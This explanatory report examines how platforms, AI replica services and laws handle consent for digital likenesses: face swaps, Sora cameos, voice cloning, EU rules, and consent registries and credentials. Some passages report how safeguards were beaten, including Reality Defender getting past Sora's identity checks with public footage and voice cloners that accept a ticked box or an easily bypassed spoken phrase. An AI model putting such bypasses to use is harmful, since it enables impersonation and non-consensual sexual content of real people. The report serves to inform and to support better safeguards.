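Both accounts can be true. A platform usually deals with a bank or processor, which bears some of the risk if the platform breaks a card network's rules. The bank or processor may demand more than the network does. These demands are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell who decided that a particular figure was unacceptable. Platforms also have a reason to blame processors for rules their users hate.

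Patreon's pages suggest that its ban on realistic invented people goes further than the consent rule it attributes to the card networks. As Patreon describes that rule, creators need written consent from "real humans" who appear in their work, so the rule wouldn't cover invented people. Patreon says it has separate AI rules for adult pages and other pages to comply with its own policies and its payment partners' requirements, but it doesn't say which of the two led to this ban. It may have chosen the wider ban because it can't show a payment company which of the realistic figures on its site are invented.

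### Social networks, advertising and dating

General social networks mostly allow invented people but ask for the content to be labelled. According to AI Creator Ops, TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic altered content in certain contexts. Meta, which owns Instagram, requires disclosure for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio. Meta's list doesn't include still photographs, which may explain why someone could run an account like Emily Hart's without labelling her pictures, though Meta also applies some labels itself.

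A platform's verification badge can add to the confusion by appearing on an account that doesn't belong to the person shown. *Nobody is safe from celebrity AI deepfakes* (gen-ai.news, October 2026) described a fake Instagram account for the actress Mia Goth that had a blue checkmark and more than a million followers. The account posted an AI-generated picture of her soon after news of her divorce.

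Stock photography sites have a different worry, because their customers may use a picture in an advertisement. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* bars the names of real known people from the titles and prompts of generated images, with an exception for some editorial content. This rule is easy to enforce because a reviewer only has to read the text. But a prompt that names nobody can still produce a face that looks like a real person.

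Platforms that sell advertising also have to deal with replicas. In September 2026 the Guardian reported that an Instagram advertisement, made from an old selfie, showed the lifestyle blogger Emily Schuman holding a weight-loss drug she had never endorsed. SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026), which summarizes the report, says that Schuman and her manager spent weeks trying to get Meta to remove the advertisement. Her followers had spotted it before she did.

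Dating services have the strongest reason to refuse invented people, since members expect to meet the person in a profile. They can compare a live selfie with the profile photos, as a bank compares one with a passport photo. An invented face should fail this check unless the member also uses a face swap in front of the camera. But a fraudster who uses photos of his own face and lies about everything else will pass.

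### Enforcement

Victims of face swaps have struggled to get platforms to act, partly because the finished video no longer shows their face. Ashley Suarez, a model with nearly 500,000 followers, learned that an account called "Elizabeth Reid" was using her videos with another face, according to *Faceswap deepfakes are a growing problem online that's costing creators millions* (Sternlicht, 2024). Fans had recognized her parents' house in the background. Suarez hired a company to get the videos removed, but Instagram replied that it wasn't clear the company owned the rights or could act for the person who did. The company charged her family $2,000 to $3,000 a month, and the account disappeared only after the company threatened the impostor with legal action.

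Platforms removed other accounts when reporters asked about them. Carolina Samani complained for months about "Julia Rossi", an account with 210,000 followers that used Samani's videos, but Instagram removed it only while Sternlicht was investigating. Meta and Fanvue also removed accounts after 404 Media contacted them for its report on face swaps. These cases don't show how many accounts the platforms find without help, because reporters tend to write about the ones the platforms missed. But none of these accounts was hard to find, and some had operated for months with large audiences.

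Sternlicht also found hackers on an online forum claiming that Fanvue didn't compare the photo on a creator's license with the person in the content. This is weak evidence, and Fanvue did not comment. The comparison would be pointless for an openly invented figure, who isn't supposed to look like the operator.

The newest rules concentrate on removal. In June 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, called for easier and more effective ways for ordinary people to report sexualized deepfakes (Moon, 2026, *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*). A month earlier, Fanvue promised in its *New Policy* (2026) to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. It also promised to take reasonable steps against "substantially similar copies", while the Take It Down Act covers only identical ones. The request must come from the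 person depicted or their representative. A woman like Suarez, whose body is in the video but whose face isn't, may first have to persuade Fanvue that she is the person depicted.

A lawsuit in Arizona could show how well checking an account's operator protects the women in the pictures. Three women sued several men and companies in January 2026 (Axios, *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry*, 2026), alleging that the defendants used the women's ordinary Instagram posts to create sexual content. Their *Complaint and Petition for Damages* also accuses a service called AI ModelForge of teaching customers to build AI influencers from real women without their consent, promote them on social media and earn money from them on sites such as Fanvue. The women still have to prove these allegations. If they are right, each customer could have given Fanvue a genuine ID and a matching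 selfie, and labelled every picture as AI, without the woman in the source photographs knowing.

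## How consent is taken from a real person for a replica

A company that wants to copy a person with their permission has to hear from that person, not just from its customer. Most services that do this ask the person to record themselves.

### The usual sequence

The customer first supplies a new recording or older footage of the source person as reference material. The source person then reads a statement or some random numbers aloud. Software checks that she spoke the right words and compares her face or voice with the reference material. Finally, she or the service decides who may use the replica.

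A recording like this can establish three separate facts: that the speaker is present, that she is the person in the reference material, and that she agrees to the customer's intended use. Random numbers help with the first, as random gestures do in a bank's selfie check. But the customer could still upload footage of Claire and ask another woman to read the numbers. Claire herself might also pass the checks for presence and identity even if she had agreed to appear in a training video for nurses and not in an advertisement for a diet drug.

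Some services avoid the comparison by building the replica from the live recording itself. Google's Gemini app asks users to turn their heads and read out random numbers (Sharma, 2026, *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone*), then produces an avatar with their face and voice. Google says in *Create, use & manage your avatar* that it may use the recordings to check that a real person is giving permission, but not to identify anyone. It therefore relies on instructing users that the account owner must make the recording. Google limits the feature to adults and excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*.

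YouTube asks for a government ID before it will search for copies of a creator's face, while its avatar tool asks for only a live selfie and a voice recording. One reason for the stricter check is that a false likeness claim can block other people's videos. But someone who got past the live selfie check with another person's face would have a realistic replica of that person.

YouTube lets only an avatar's owner use it to make original videos, so the owner decides whether each one is made. Other users may be able to remix a published video, but the owner can opt out, which also deletes existing video remixes.

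### Sora's cameos

OpenAI's video app Sora went further by letting people lend their likenesses to other users. At its launch on 30 September 2025, *Launching Sora responsibly* (OpenAI, 2025) promised users "end-to-end" control of their likenesses. A user recorded a short video of their face, and the app ran a liveness check and created a "cameo" that could appear in generated videos. The owner could keep the cameo private, share it with friends or open it to every user, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

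According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora blocked videos of real people other than cameo owners, and at first restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people. Owners could see every video that included their cameo, even other users' unpublished drafts, and could delete the videos or withdraw access to the cameo.

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it got past Sora's identity safeguards within 24 hours. According to Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, Reality Defender's researchers used public footage of executives and entertainers and succeeded with every person they tried. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system to do it, while Reality Defender's chief executive said any smart tenth-grader could have found the tools. Reality Defender benefits from publicity about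 such failures, but OpenAI did not deny that the method worked. If the app accepts a fake face as live, it records the consent of someone who was never there. Banks face the same weakness with false video.

Owners could choose who used their cameo but at first had almost no control over what those people did with it, 9to5Mac reported. Better liveness detection could not fix this problem. A woman who let her friends use her likeness had not agreed to any particular video, and she might learn of one only when it appeared in her list. OpenAI then added preferences, such as a request that the cameo always wear a fedora. By March 2026, owners could also turn on stricter limits on embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

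Meanwhile, OpenAI had loosened its rule on other people's photographs, letting users turn pictures of family and friends into videos after attesting that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content limits to these videos than to cameos, which reduced the possible harm, but the only evidence of consent was the user's word.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also announced plans to earn money from cameos. Scientific American suggested that owners could set their own terms and be paid for each use, which would have made consent more specific, but the service closed before this happened. In October 2025 OpenAI had added separate "character cameos" for pets and objects, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora*. It later renamed cameos "characters" after losing a legal dispute with the company Cameo, according to iAfrica.

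On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora to concentrate its staff and computing power elsewhere (Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026)). The app and website shut on 26 April, and outside developers' last day of access was set for 24 September. OpenAI promised in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* to permanently delete data associated with people's use of Sora after any final export period. But users could export the videos they had made, including any that included friends' cameos, and those friends can no longer find or delete the copies through Sora.

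### Voice cloning by checkbox

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American product-testing nonprofit, assessed six voice-cloning companies with free or cheap products. It tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio and succeeded easily with four of them: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* that these four only asked the customer to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Consumer Reports chose the six to show a range of safeguards, so four out of six is not an estimate for the industry.

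Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a specific phrase first. That is a better test, but Consumer Reports noted that Descript's version was easy to bypass, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Four companies, including Descript, let anyone open an account with a name, an email address or both.

Consumer Reports recommended that voice-cloning companies ask for a recording of a unique script and collect customers' credit card details. Card details help investigators find a customer who commits fraud, but they don't show that the person whose voice was cloned agreed. The recording can show this, at least if the company also checks that the voice in it matches the one being cloned.

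Little seems to have changed at Speechify, one of the four. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate the company, alleging that users can still clone a voice from seconds of audio by doing little more than ticking a checkbox. The group cited $3.5 billion in reported losses to impersonation scams in 2025, but that figure covers every kind of impersonation and doesn't separate out losses involving cloned voices.

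### What the stricter services establish

For its "professional" clones, ElevenLabs has the customer read lines aloud and checks that the recording sounds like the uploaded samples, as its *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* explains. A match is evidence that the owner of the voice was at the microphone, but not of what she thought the clone was for.

Companies that make video avatars usually ask for a spoken statement as well. D-ID's *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar* requires a webcam recording with a changing passcode. Software compares the transcript with the script and the speaker's face with the avatar footage, and also checks the voice. D-ID saves the consent for the customer to reuse with future avatars, which means one recording can cover avatars the speaker doesn't yet know about.

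Synthesia's *Photo avatars content moderation* requires the speaker to say she knows that the company will turn her likeness into an avatar and that the avatar can be used to generate videos. HeyGen's statement, which Pictory's *What is the consent footage needed to create an avatar clone* reproduces, gives HeyGen permission to build an avatar for use on its platform. Neither statement names a subject, an audience or an end date.

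The source person does not have to be in the same room as the customer. According to HeyGen's *Recording your consent video*, the customer can send the source person a QR code so that she can record on her own phone. Large business customers can upload a finished consent video instead, in which case HeyGen has no live capture and has to trust the business.

| Service | Is the speaker present? | Is she the person replicated? | What does she agree to? |
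|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify, as alleged in 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Nothing; the customer ticks a box |
| ElevenLabs, professional clone | Lines read aloud | Voice must match the samples | The voice match doesn't show this |
| Google and YouTube avatars | Live selfie and voice | Avatar made from the same recording | An avatar for her own account |
| Sora cameo, now closed | Liveness check | Cameo made from the same recording | Use by the people she chose |
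| D-ID | Webcam and changing passcode | Face and voice comparison | Avatars, including future ones |
| Synthesia | Live video and passcode | Must match the photo | An avatar that can make videos |
| HeyGen | Live video, except for large businesses | Face comparison | An avatar on HeyGen's platform |

Even the strictest of these services establish only that the person agreed to a replica, not to a particular use of it. That agreement may be enough for a company's training videos, but it is much too vague for sexual material.

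### The EU's standard for intimate material

The EU's ban on sexual images of identifiable people without their consent makes the quality of the evidence of consent a legal question. Under Recital 12 of the EU regulation, safeguards for systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people should include ways of distributing the system that enable the "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" of the person depicted, in compliance with EU data protection law. The recital doesn't name a method.

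Most of the detailed rules come from data protection law, which requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For sensitive data, such as facts about a person's sex life, consent must generally also be explicit. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and she must be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it. The customer can't consent for her by ticking a box. A live statement that mentions only "an avatar" is probably too vague, since it doesn't tell her that the avatar will be naked.

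The ban requires consent "for that generation", which could mean each picture or a described kind of picture. If Lily Phillips's AI twin sends subscribers thousands of explicit pictures, she can't approve each one as it appears. The more natural reading is that she can agree in advance to a category, provided that she can predict what it includes. Data protection law ties specific consent to specific purposes, which supports this reading. A reliable record would then contain:

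- a live recording of the source person, matched to the likeness in the system;
- her separate agreement to sexual material, naming the acts, where people will see them and an end date;
- a log that links each generated picture to that agreement;
- the date of any withdrawal and what the company did about it.

This record would be as dangerous to leak as the performer files that North Carolina requires, but if the company deleted everything immediately, it couldn't show that the person had consented. It could limit the risk by storing the recording separately from the sexual content and deleting it once legal claims are no longer possible.

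HeyGen's *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* gives the company's contract with the user as the legal basis for making the avatar, and explicit consent as the basis for comparing faces. The contract wouldn't be enough for intimate material, because the ban requires consent to the generation itself. It is also a weak basis when the source person is somebody else's employee who scanned a QR code, because the contract has to be with her.

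### What contracts add

A contract can describe a use in far more detail than a thirty-second statement. California's Labor Code has a rule for replicas in contracts for personal or professional services. It makes a clause unenforceable, for new performances recorded since the start of 2025, if three conditions all hold:

- The clause allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
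- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the actual uses don't fit the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording.
- Neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose agreement covers replicas represented the person.

Suppose Nina signs a clause that lets a producer use her replica "for any purpose". If nobody represented her, the producer can't enforce the clause for a new scene of a kind she never filmed. If a lawyer negotiated the replica terms and she signed a clear statement of the price, the producer can enforce the clause even though it is vague. This exception depends on the lawyer protecting her, which he may not do if the producer chose him.

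The first condition also works badly in the worst case, where a replica performs an act the person always refuses. A producer who did this with Nina's replica could argue that the rule doesn't apply because she would never have done that work in person. A court might well reject that argument, but a contract can avoid it by listing excluded acts.

The 2023 film and television agreement of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, distinguishes replicas made with the actor's participation from those made independently, for example from old footage. Both need the actor's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of the use, and the agreement also sets rules on pay. The union's 2025 video game agreement lets performers suspend consent to new generated material during a strike. Otherwise a studio could keep generating a striking actor's performances.

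Few adult performers have a union contract of this kind, so the release they sign on the day matters more. A release that lets a producer edit and resell a scene "in any form" could be read to include face swaps, though Nina may have been thinking of trailers. A clearer release would ask her separately about:

- putting another face on her body;
- putting her face on another body;
- generating acts she did not perform;
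- training an AI model on the footage.

She could accept the first and refuse the rest. North Carolina would still require her consent to the distribution of each specific image the producer made.

Outside entertainment, some organizations limit how they may alter a person's likeness. The University of Minnesota's *Consent to use likeness* form allows AI to enlarge an image but not to alter a voice. The university also promises not to remove or reposition people, so someone who signs the form knows fairly well how she might be shown.

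Consent also needs a time limit, because a woman who agrees to a replica at 22 may not want it still in use when she is 40. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES bill would have limited a living adult's licence to ten years and required a written, signed agreement with a reasonably specific description of uses. D-ID's description of its reusable consent video includes no comparable time limit.

### Coercion

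A man who can force Nina to sign a form can also force her to read a passcode aloud. Remote recording makes this easier, because no employee of the service meets her.

Pressure can also look lawful. If a producer offers Nina a day's filming only if she also agrees to a replica, she may sign to get the day's pay. Under EU data protection law, consent is suspect when a contract is conditional on data uses it doesn't need. Filming doesn't require a replica, so Nina would have a good argument that her consent to one was not freely given.

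A service could ask the performer to agree to the replica a week after the shoot, through an account that only she controls, and ask again before any new kind of use. This would help against a pushy producer but much less against a violent partner who controls her phone, so removal on request would still matter.

### Withdrawal

The effect of withdrawing consent depends on where the person's likeness is stored. If it is in one video on one site, the site can delete the file. Copies on other sites are harder to find, but each can still be deleted.

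When a user deletes the recording used to make a Google avatar, Google removes the face and voice data, and the user can't make new videos with that avatar. Published videos stay up until the user deletes them separately. Google also deletes recordings unused for three years, which limits how long forgotten avatars last, but users still need a way to withdraw consent.

If a developer trains a small add-on model on Nina alone, he can delete the file, though others may have downloaded it, as happened to many of the models that Civitai removed. If he trains a large model on Nina and 9,999 other performers, he has no separate file for Nina to delete. Training repeatedly adjusts the same numbers in response to everybody's pictures, so he can't subtract the effect of hers afterwards.

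Suppose 1% of those 10,000 people withdraw each month. If each person has a separate file, the developer deletes 100 files. If they share one model, he has to retrain it every month without the 100 people who just withdrew, or leave them in it until the next version. He could instead train the model to forget them, or block their names in prompts, but neither is easy to verify. A model that no longer produces Nina's face from her name may still produce it from a description.

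Developers can make it practical to withdraw consent by keeping each person's likeness in a separate recording or add-on file and out of the shared model. Google says it doesn't train its generative models on avatar recordings, except to address abuse or harm. OpenAI listed user-provided information among Sora 2's training data but didn't say whether that included cameo recordings. If it did, deleting a cameo would not have removed its influence on a model already trained.

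Under EU data protection law, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, but it ends the permission for later processing. Hosting a video is processing, so a site that relied only on Nina's consent would generally have to take the video down. A site that relied on a contract could argue that it may keep hosting it. European data protection authorities said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so a developer can't assume that its data protection duties ended when training did. Whether a particular model still contains Nina's data has to be decided case by case.

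### Replicas of the dead

A dead person can't read a passcode for a live capture, so the only evidence of consent is what they signed while alive or what their heirs sign now. Synthesia refuses photos of dead people. OpenAI took longer to settle its policy for Sora. WBUR (2025) reported that users made so many fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI and his family announced a ban on his likeness two weeks after Sora's launch. The delay left the work of getting a ban to King's family, and most families have less influence with OpenAI.

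In the United States, state law largely decides who can sign for someone who has died. California lets people transfer this right by contract or will. If they don't, it passes to the family, and those who consent must together hold more than half of it. If a man left a widow and two children from his first marriage, she would hold half and each child a quarter, so licensing his replica would require her consent and that of at least one child.

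| Rule | How long the right lasts after death |
|---|---|
| California | 70 years |
| New York | 40 years |
| Tennessee | 10 years, then for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially |
| Danish proposal | 50 years |
| NO FAKES, in its 2025 wording | 10 years, renewable up to 70 if the heirs keep using it |

Rights over a dead person's likeness mainly protect its commercial value, though California extended its law in 2024 to replicas in films and sound recordings. Heirs who inherit that value may have a financial reason to approve a replica the person would have hated. A consent clause the person signed while alive is better evidence of their wishes. Under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement, an actor's consent to a replica generally continues after death unless its terms provide otherwise.

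Sexual replicas of the dead are a harder case in Europe. The EU ban requires the consent of the "identifiable natural person" shown, and it defines valid consent using EU data protection law, which doesn't apply to the dead. A court could hold that the ban doesn't protect a dead woman, or that it does and nobody can consent for her. If Lily Phillips died, it would be unclear whether the permission she gave for her twin still counted, and nobody could withdraw it.

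## Registries and signed records of consent

A company that makes a replica of someone with her permission usually keeps the consent video itself, and other companies can't see it. Someone who refuses all replicas has no such video. A public registry could record her refusal, and a signed record could show what a person has agreed to, even to companies she has never dealt with.

### The Human Consent Standard

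On 12 May 2026 the actress Cate Blanchett and three co-founders launched RSL Media, a nonprofit that wants AI systems to look up a person's wishes before using their face, voice or work. RSL stands for Really Simple Licensing, a format in which websites state how AI systems may use their content. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) attaches those terms to a web address, while RSL Media's Human Consent Standard attaches them to a person, so that their choice applies wherever their likeness appears. RightsTech's *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes* reproduces draft wording that applies the terms to "Rights Subjects as abstract legal entities" and not to individual files. The standard's specification was public but not yet final in May, according to heise's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems*.

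RSL Media (2026) announced that people would be able to declare permissions for their identity, creative works, fictional characters and trademarks. The registry opened on 23 June with identity only, which covers name, image, likeness, voice and movement, according to RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026). Registrants verify their identity, receive a Human Consent ID and choose one of three settings: allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness* reported that the sign-up form asks for a name, a profession, and a website or social media account, and accepts people in the United States and the EU. Agents and guilds can handle requests for the people they represent. RSL Media's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists estates among those who can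 publish permissions, which would let a dead actor's heirs use the registry.

RSL Media has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation. According to its home page, *Protect Human Creativity*, it is not a licensing organization and wanted a name that didn't suggest one.

Most people who are willing to license anything will probably choose the middle setting, "allowed with terms". A woman who would appear in a training video but never in pornography, for example, has to choose it. An AI system can obey "prohibited" without further information, but for "allowed with terms" it has to find out what the terms are. The draft standard provides for license servers that could answer such requests automatically.

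### Who has agreed to check the registry

*A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), by the American law firm Venable, points out that the standard lacks the force of law and gives nobody a new right to sue. A declaration could still be useful evidence, since a company that ignored Claire's public refusal would struggle to argue that it thought she wouldn't mind. Venable suggests that if the NO FAKES bill became law, failing to check the registry might count as evidence that a company knowingly disregarded her rights. RightsTech is more sceptical because the original RSL format rests on copyright, which federal law clearly protects, whereas no federal law makes a person's likeness her property.

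The foundation's home page lists 12 supporters: ten actors and filmmakers, the talent agency CAA and the Music Artists Coalition. None of them develops AI models. The rock band 311 has reserved Consent IDs for the group and its members, according to 311's *Protect Human Creativity through RSL Media*. A co-chief executive of Flawless, which makes AI tools for filmmakers, praised the registry at its launch, but neither launch announcement contains a promise from Flawless or any other AI company to check it. The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) noted that the registry can't force anyone to honor it.

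An AI company could follow the original RSL format exactly and never check the registry. Under RSL 1.0, software must ignore any extension it does not recognize and work out a license only from RSL's own terms. RightsTech describes the Human Consent Standard as a module within RSL. If it is such an extension, a crawler that does not recognize it can collect a photographer's portraits of Claire when his website permits AI training, whatever she has declared elsewhere. The photographer's permission covers his copyright, not Claire's likeness, so a careful company would need permission from both, but RSL 1.0 requires it to check only his.

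Gizmodo also objected that people who register give a lot of personal data to a third party. The drawback is greatest for people who most need to keep their identity private. An adult performer who wants to prohibit replicas of her stage persona must either link it to her legal identity in someone else's database or leave it unprotected.

### The lookup problem

An image generator can consult a registry only if it has an identity to look up. A studio that wants to license a particular actor's likeness can simply ask for her ID. According to RightsTech, HAND ID, which launched in 2024, serves this purpose by identifying people, their likenesses and their animated characters. But someone making an unwanted replica has no reason to supply an ID.

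If a user types Sydney Sweeney's name, the service can search a registry for it. If he uploads her photograph and asks for a blonde nurse, there is no name to search for. Many training photographs of private people also have no caption that names them. Even when there is a name, it can lead to the wrong person. There are probably several real women called Emily Hart. If one of them had registered and prohibited everything, a search for the name would have blocked Sam's pictures even though they didn't look like her, and nobody would have checked the photograph of Sweeney.

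A picture on a social network has no prompt attached, so the network would have to search the registry by face. A face search in a gallery of millions also returns strangers, and the registry would need a face template for everyone in it.

Rarimo's *Digital likeness registry*, a design note from a company that builds identity software, proposes filing each entry under a value that software extracts from the person's biometric data, along with a policy such as "PROHIBITED" or "PAYABLE". A search would then need no name. But an exact index works only if every photograph of Claire produces the same value and photographs of other people produce different ones. Face templates change with light, angle and age, so the extractor has to round off the differences. Too little rounding gives Claire several values, so most searches miss her, while too much gives her the same value as strangers. And if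 anyone can run the extractor, a stalker with her photograph can find out whether she has registered and on what terms.

### What Content Credentials record

Another approach is to attach the evidence to the file, so that nobody needs to look it up. Content Credentials are signed records, attached to a file, of how it was made and edited. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies.

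The program that creates a picture writes a list of statements, called assertions, such as the date and that a generative model made the picture. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. It then signs the whole list with a secret key, which normally belongs to the company behind the camera, editing program or image generator. A viewer's software can check the signature and the hash to confirm that the company made these statements about this exact file. If someone opens the picture in another program that supports the standard, that program can record the original as an ingredient and sign a new list.

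None of this requires anything from the person shown. A generator can truthfully sign that it made a picture of Claire with AI, and the file will pass every check even if she has prohibited replicas. The EU AI Act's marking duty doesn't cover permission either. As the AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML* summarizes it, providers must mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable way so that others can detect it.

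The Creator Assertions Working Group, which writes additions to the C2PA standard, has specified an identity assertion that lets a person or organization sign some of a file's assertions under a verified identity. A photographer can use it to show that she took a picture, and a newspaper to show that it published one. The format is for people who helped make or publish the file. Claire could perhaps sign a finished video to show that she approves of it, but she would have to sign every video, and a replica is meant to save her that work.

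Credentials are also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't carry them, and some websites strip them from uploads. A missing credential is therefore no evidence against a file, and someone with a forbidden replica can remove the data that would identify the generator.

### Verifiable credentials and consent receipts

A consent record needs a format that other companies' software can read. Verifiable credentials, a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provide a general one. As with the digital proofs of age described earlier, an issuer signs a statement, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks the signature.

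A replica requires two linked credentials. A government or bank first issues Claire a credential showing that a particular signing key belongs to her. She then uses that key to issue a credential to the company that wants to copy her. The company holds this second credential because it will have to show its permission to others.

Consent receipts come from data protection. Kantara Initiative (2018), an industry group that works on digital identity, defined a receipt as a record of the authority that a person grants an organization to process her personal data. Both people and software can read the receipt. ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies — Consent record information structure* (2023) sets out a common structure for recording consent, giving people a copy of the record and managing consent over time. ISO has marked the standard for revision.

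Claire's photographs are personal data, so a receipt could cover them. But these formats are meant for any kind of personal data, such as an email address on a mailing list. A company that wanted to record which acts a replica may perform, or which finished videos depend on Claire's consent, would have to add its own fields.

Individuals have also sent proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *Consent-Bound Identity Disclosure with Subject Settlement for HTTP-Native Agent Payments* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a way for AI agents to buy facts about a person only with her consent, and for her to receive a share of the payment. It relies on a separate system to prove who she is. The proposal is an independent submission, which anyone can make, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

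An IETF working group on AI preferences is trying to agree on signals that publishers can use to tell AI companies how to use their content. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, has joined the group and cites a January 2026 study that found its members were having great difficulty agreeing. IPTC expects that RSL, or a rival called Content Signals, may become the usual method if no formal standard appears.

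### A consent record, field by field

Claire agrees that a nursing school may use a replica of her in its training videos. The table shows what her record might contain.

| Field | Claire's entry | What someone else can check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An ID linked to a credential from a bank that saw her passport | The bank vouches for the ID's signing key |
| Likeness reference | Hashes of her consent video and 12 photographs | Whether a given file is one of these |
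| Grantee | The school's name and company number | Whether the publisher is this company |
| Permitted uses | Training videos for nurses; no advertising or nudity | Whether a video fits the description |
| Territory | The UK and the EU | Where the school offers the video |
| Expiry | 31 December 2028 | The date |
| Withdrawal address | A web page that shows whether she has withdrawn | Whether the record still applies |
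| Signatures | Claire's, the school's and a timestamping service's | Whether anyone changed the record after signing |

The likeness reference is the hardest field to get right. A hash can show that a photograph is exactly the one Claire supplied, but not that the woman in a new video is Claire. A face template could, but anyone who read the record could use the template to search for her elsewhere. The bank could keep the template and answer only yes or no when somebody submits a face, although it would learn about every check.

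A consent record needs to identify the grantee by more than a name, because two companies can share one. *SPICE GLUE* (2026), a draft from another IETF working group, proposes a single format for the many company identifiers already in use.

RSL's vocabulary is poorly suited to describing permitted uses. It distinguishes training an AI model, feeding content into one, and indexing, and it can restrict who uses the content, for instance to schools. It has no term for nudity or advertising. Its broadest term, "ai-all", includes AI uses the specification doesn't yet list. A record that gave the school "ai-all" rights to Claire's face would be too broad. Kugler (2024), a legal scholar, argues that likeness licenses regularly contain overbroad terms, and that these did less harm when a studio could only reuse the film it had.

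Limits on territory and time are easier to check than to apply. RSL can limit a permission to listed countries, but a nurse in Canada may be able to open a video on a British website. Claire's record has to state whether the school must take down its old videos at the end of 2028 or only stop making new ones.

How quickly a withdrawal takes effect depends on how often the school's software checks the record. Under RSL 1.0, software that has read a set of terms may rely on them for 30 days before it checks again, unless the publisher specifies another period. If Claire's record used that default and the school's software made ten videos a day, it could make up to 300 videos after she withdrew. The shortest period RSL allows is one day.

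The withdrawal address also has to keep working for as long as the record is in use. The consent registry opened in June at an address under the name RSL Media, and its home page now directs people to an address under the foundation's new name. An old address can redirect visitors only while somebody maintains it. Correcting the address inside a signed record requires a new signature.

Claire's signature is stronger evidence of her consent if only she controls the key. If the school's software creates and stores her key, the school can sign on her behalf and produce a record with both signatures without her involvement.

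### Checking the record against three videos

The school publishes a video in which Claire's replica explains how to change a dressing. A reviewer can confirm the signatures, company, use and date, check that no withdrawal is recorded, and see that the nurse looks like Claire. If the video's Content Credentials include the number of her record, the reviewer also knows which consent the school relied on. A diet advertisement with the same replica would fail the check because the record doesn't permit that use, and a copy of the video on another company's site would fail because that company is not the grantee.

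Next, the school films Nina changing a dressing and puts Claire's face on her. Claire's record passes as before, but it contains nothing about Nina, and a reviewer who sees one woman on the screen will look for one record. Nina needs her own record, with a hash of the original footage as the likeness reference, since her face isn't in the finished video. Each source person needs a record, and only the maker knows how many there are. If the editing program signed a list of the video's ingredients, the reviewer would see that it included footage of someone and could ask who she was.

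The school then generates an invented nurse, and the subject field is empty. An empty field would also be what a thief submitted if he had copied a real woman and preferred not to mention her. To tell the two apart, the school needs a different kind of record, signed by the generator:

- **Maker:** the school, which answers for the picture.
- **Tool:** the model, its version and any add-on files.
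- **Inputs:** the prompt and hashes of any reference pictures, or a statement that there were none.
- **Output:** a hash of the finished picture.
- **Complaints address:** where somebody who recognizes herself can write.

The generator can sign all of these, because each is about something it received or produced. It can't truthfully sign "this woman does not exist", because it doesn't have information about every real person.

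A signature prevents later changes to the list, but it doesn't make the list complete or identify anyone in the reference pictures. A hash of the photograph that Sam uploaded would not have identified Sweeney, although someone who had the same file could have found the match. A hosted generator can keep its signing key away from users, but if the software runs on a user's own computer, the user may be able to extract the key and sign anything.

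In a generated person's record, a complaints address replaces the withdrawal address because there is no consent to withdraw. The complaints address would help Ingrid, the dentist who happens to look like a generated woman, find out who made the picture and ask to see the record.

### Opt-in and opt-out

A consent registry can be opt-out, where companies may copy anyone who hasn't prohibited it, or opt-in, where they may copy only people who have allowed it. The Human Consent Registry records both permissions and prohibitions, so whether someone who isn't in it gets copied depends on the law and on each AI company.

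In South Africa, companies may not send electronic marketing to people who have registered a block, even if those people had previously consented, according to Mather, Stephen and colleagues (2026), in *NCC clarifies new opt-out registry rules for direct marketers*. Marketers have to clean their databases against the registry every month. This works because the rules bind marketers and because marketers already have the phone number or email address they need to look up. A likeness registry lacks both of these features.

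A likeness registry that overrode earlier consent in the same way would protect a woman whose producer had pressed her into signing. It would also let an actor back out of a finished film by changing a setting. RSL's rule is closer to that of ordinary contracts. A specific term overrides a general one, and where a permission and a prohibition are equally specific, the prohibition applies. Under that rule, Claire's detailed agreement with the nursing school would still hold despite a general "prohibited" in the registry.

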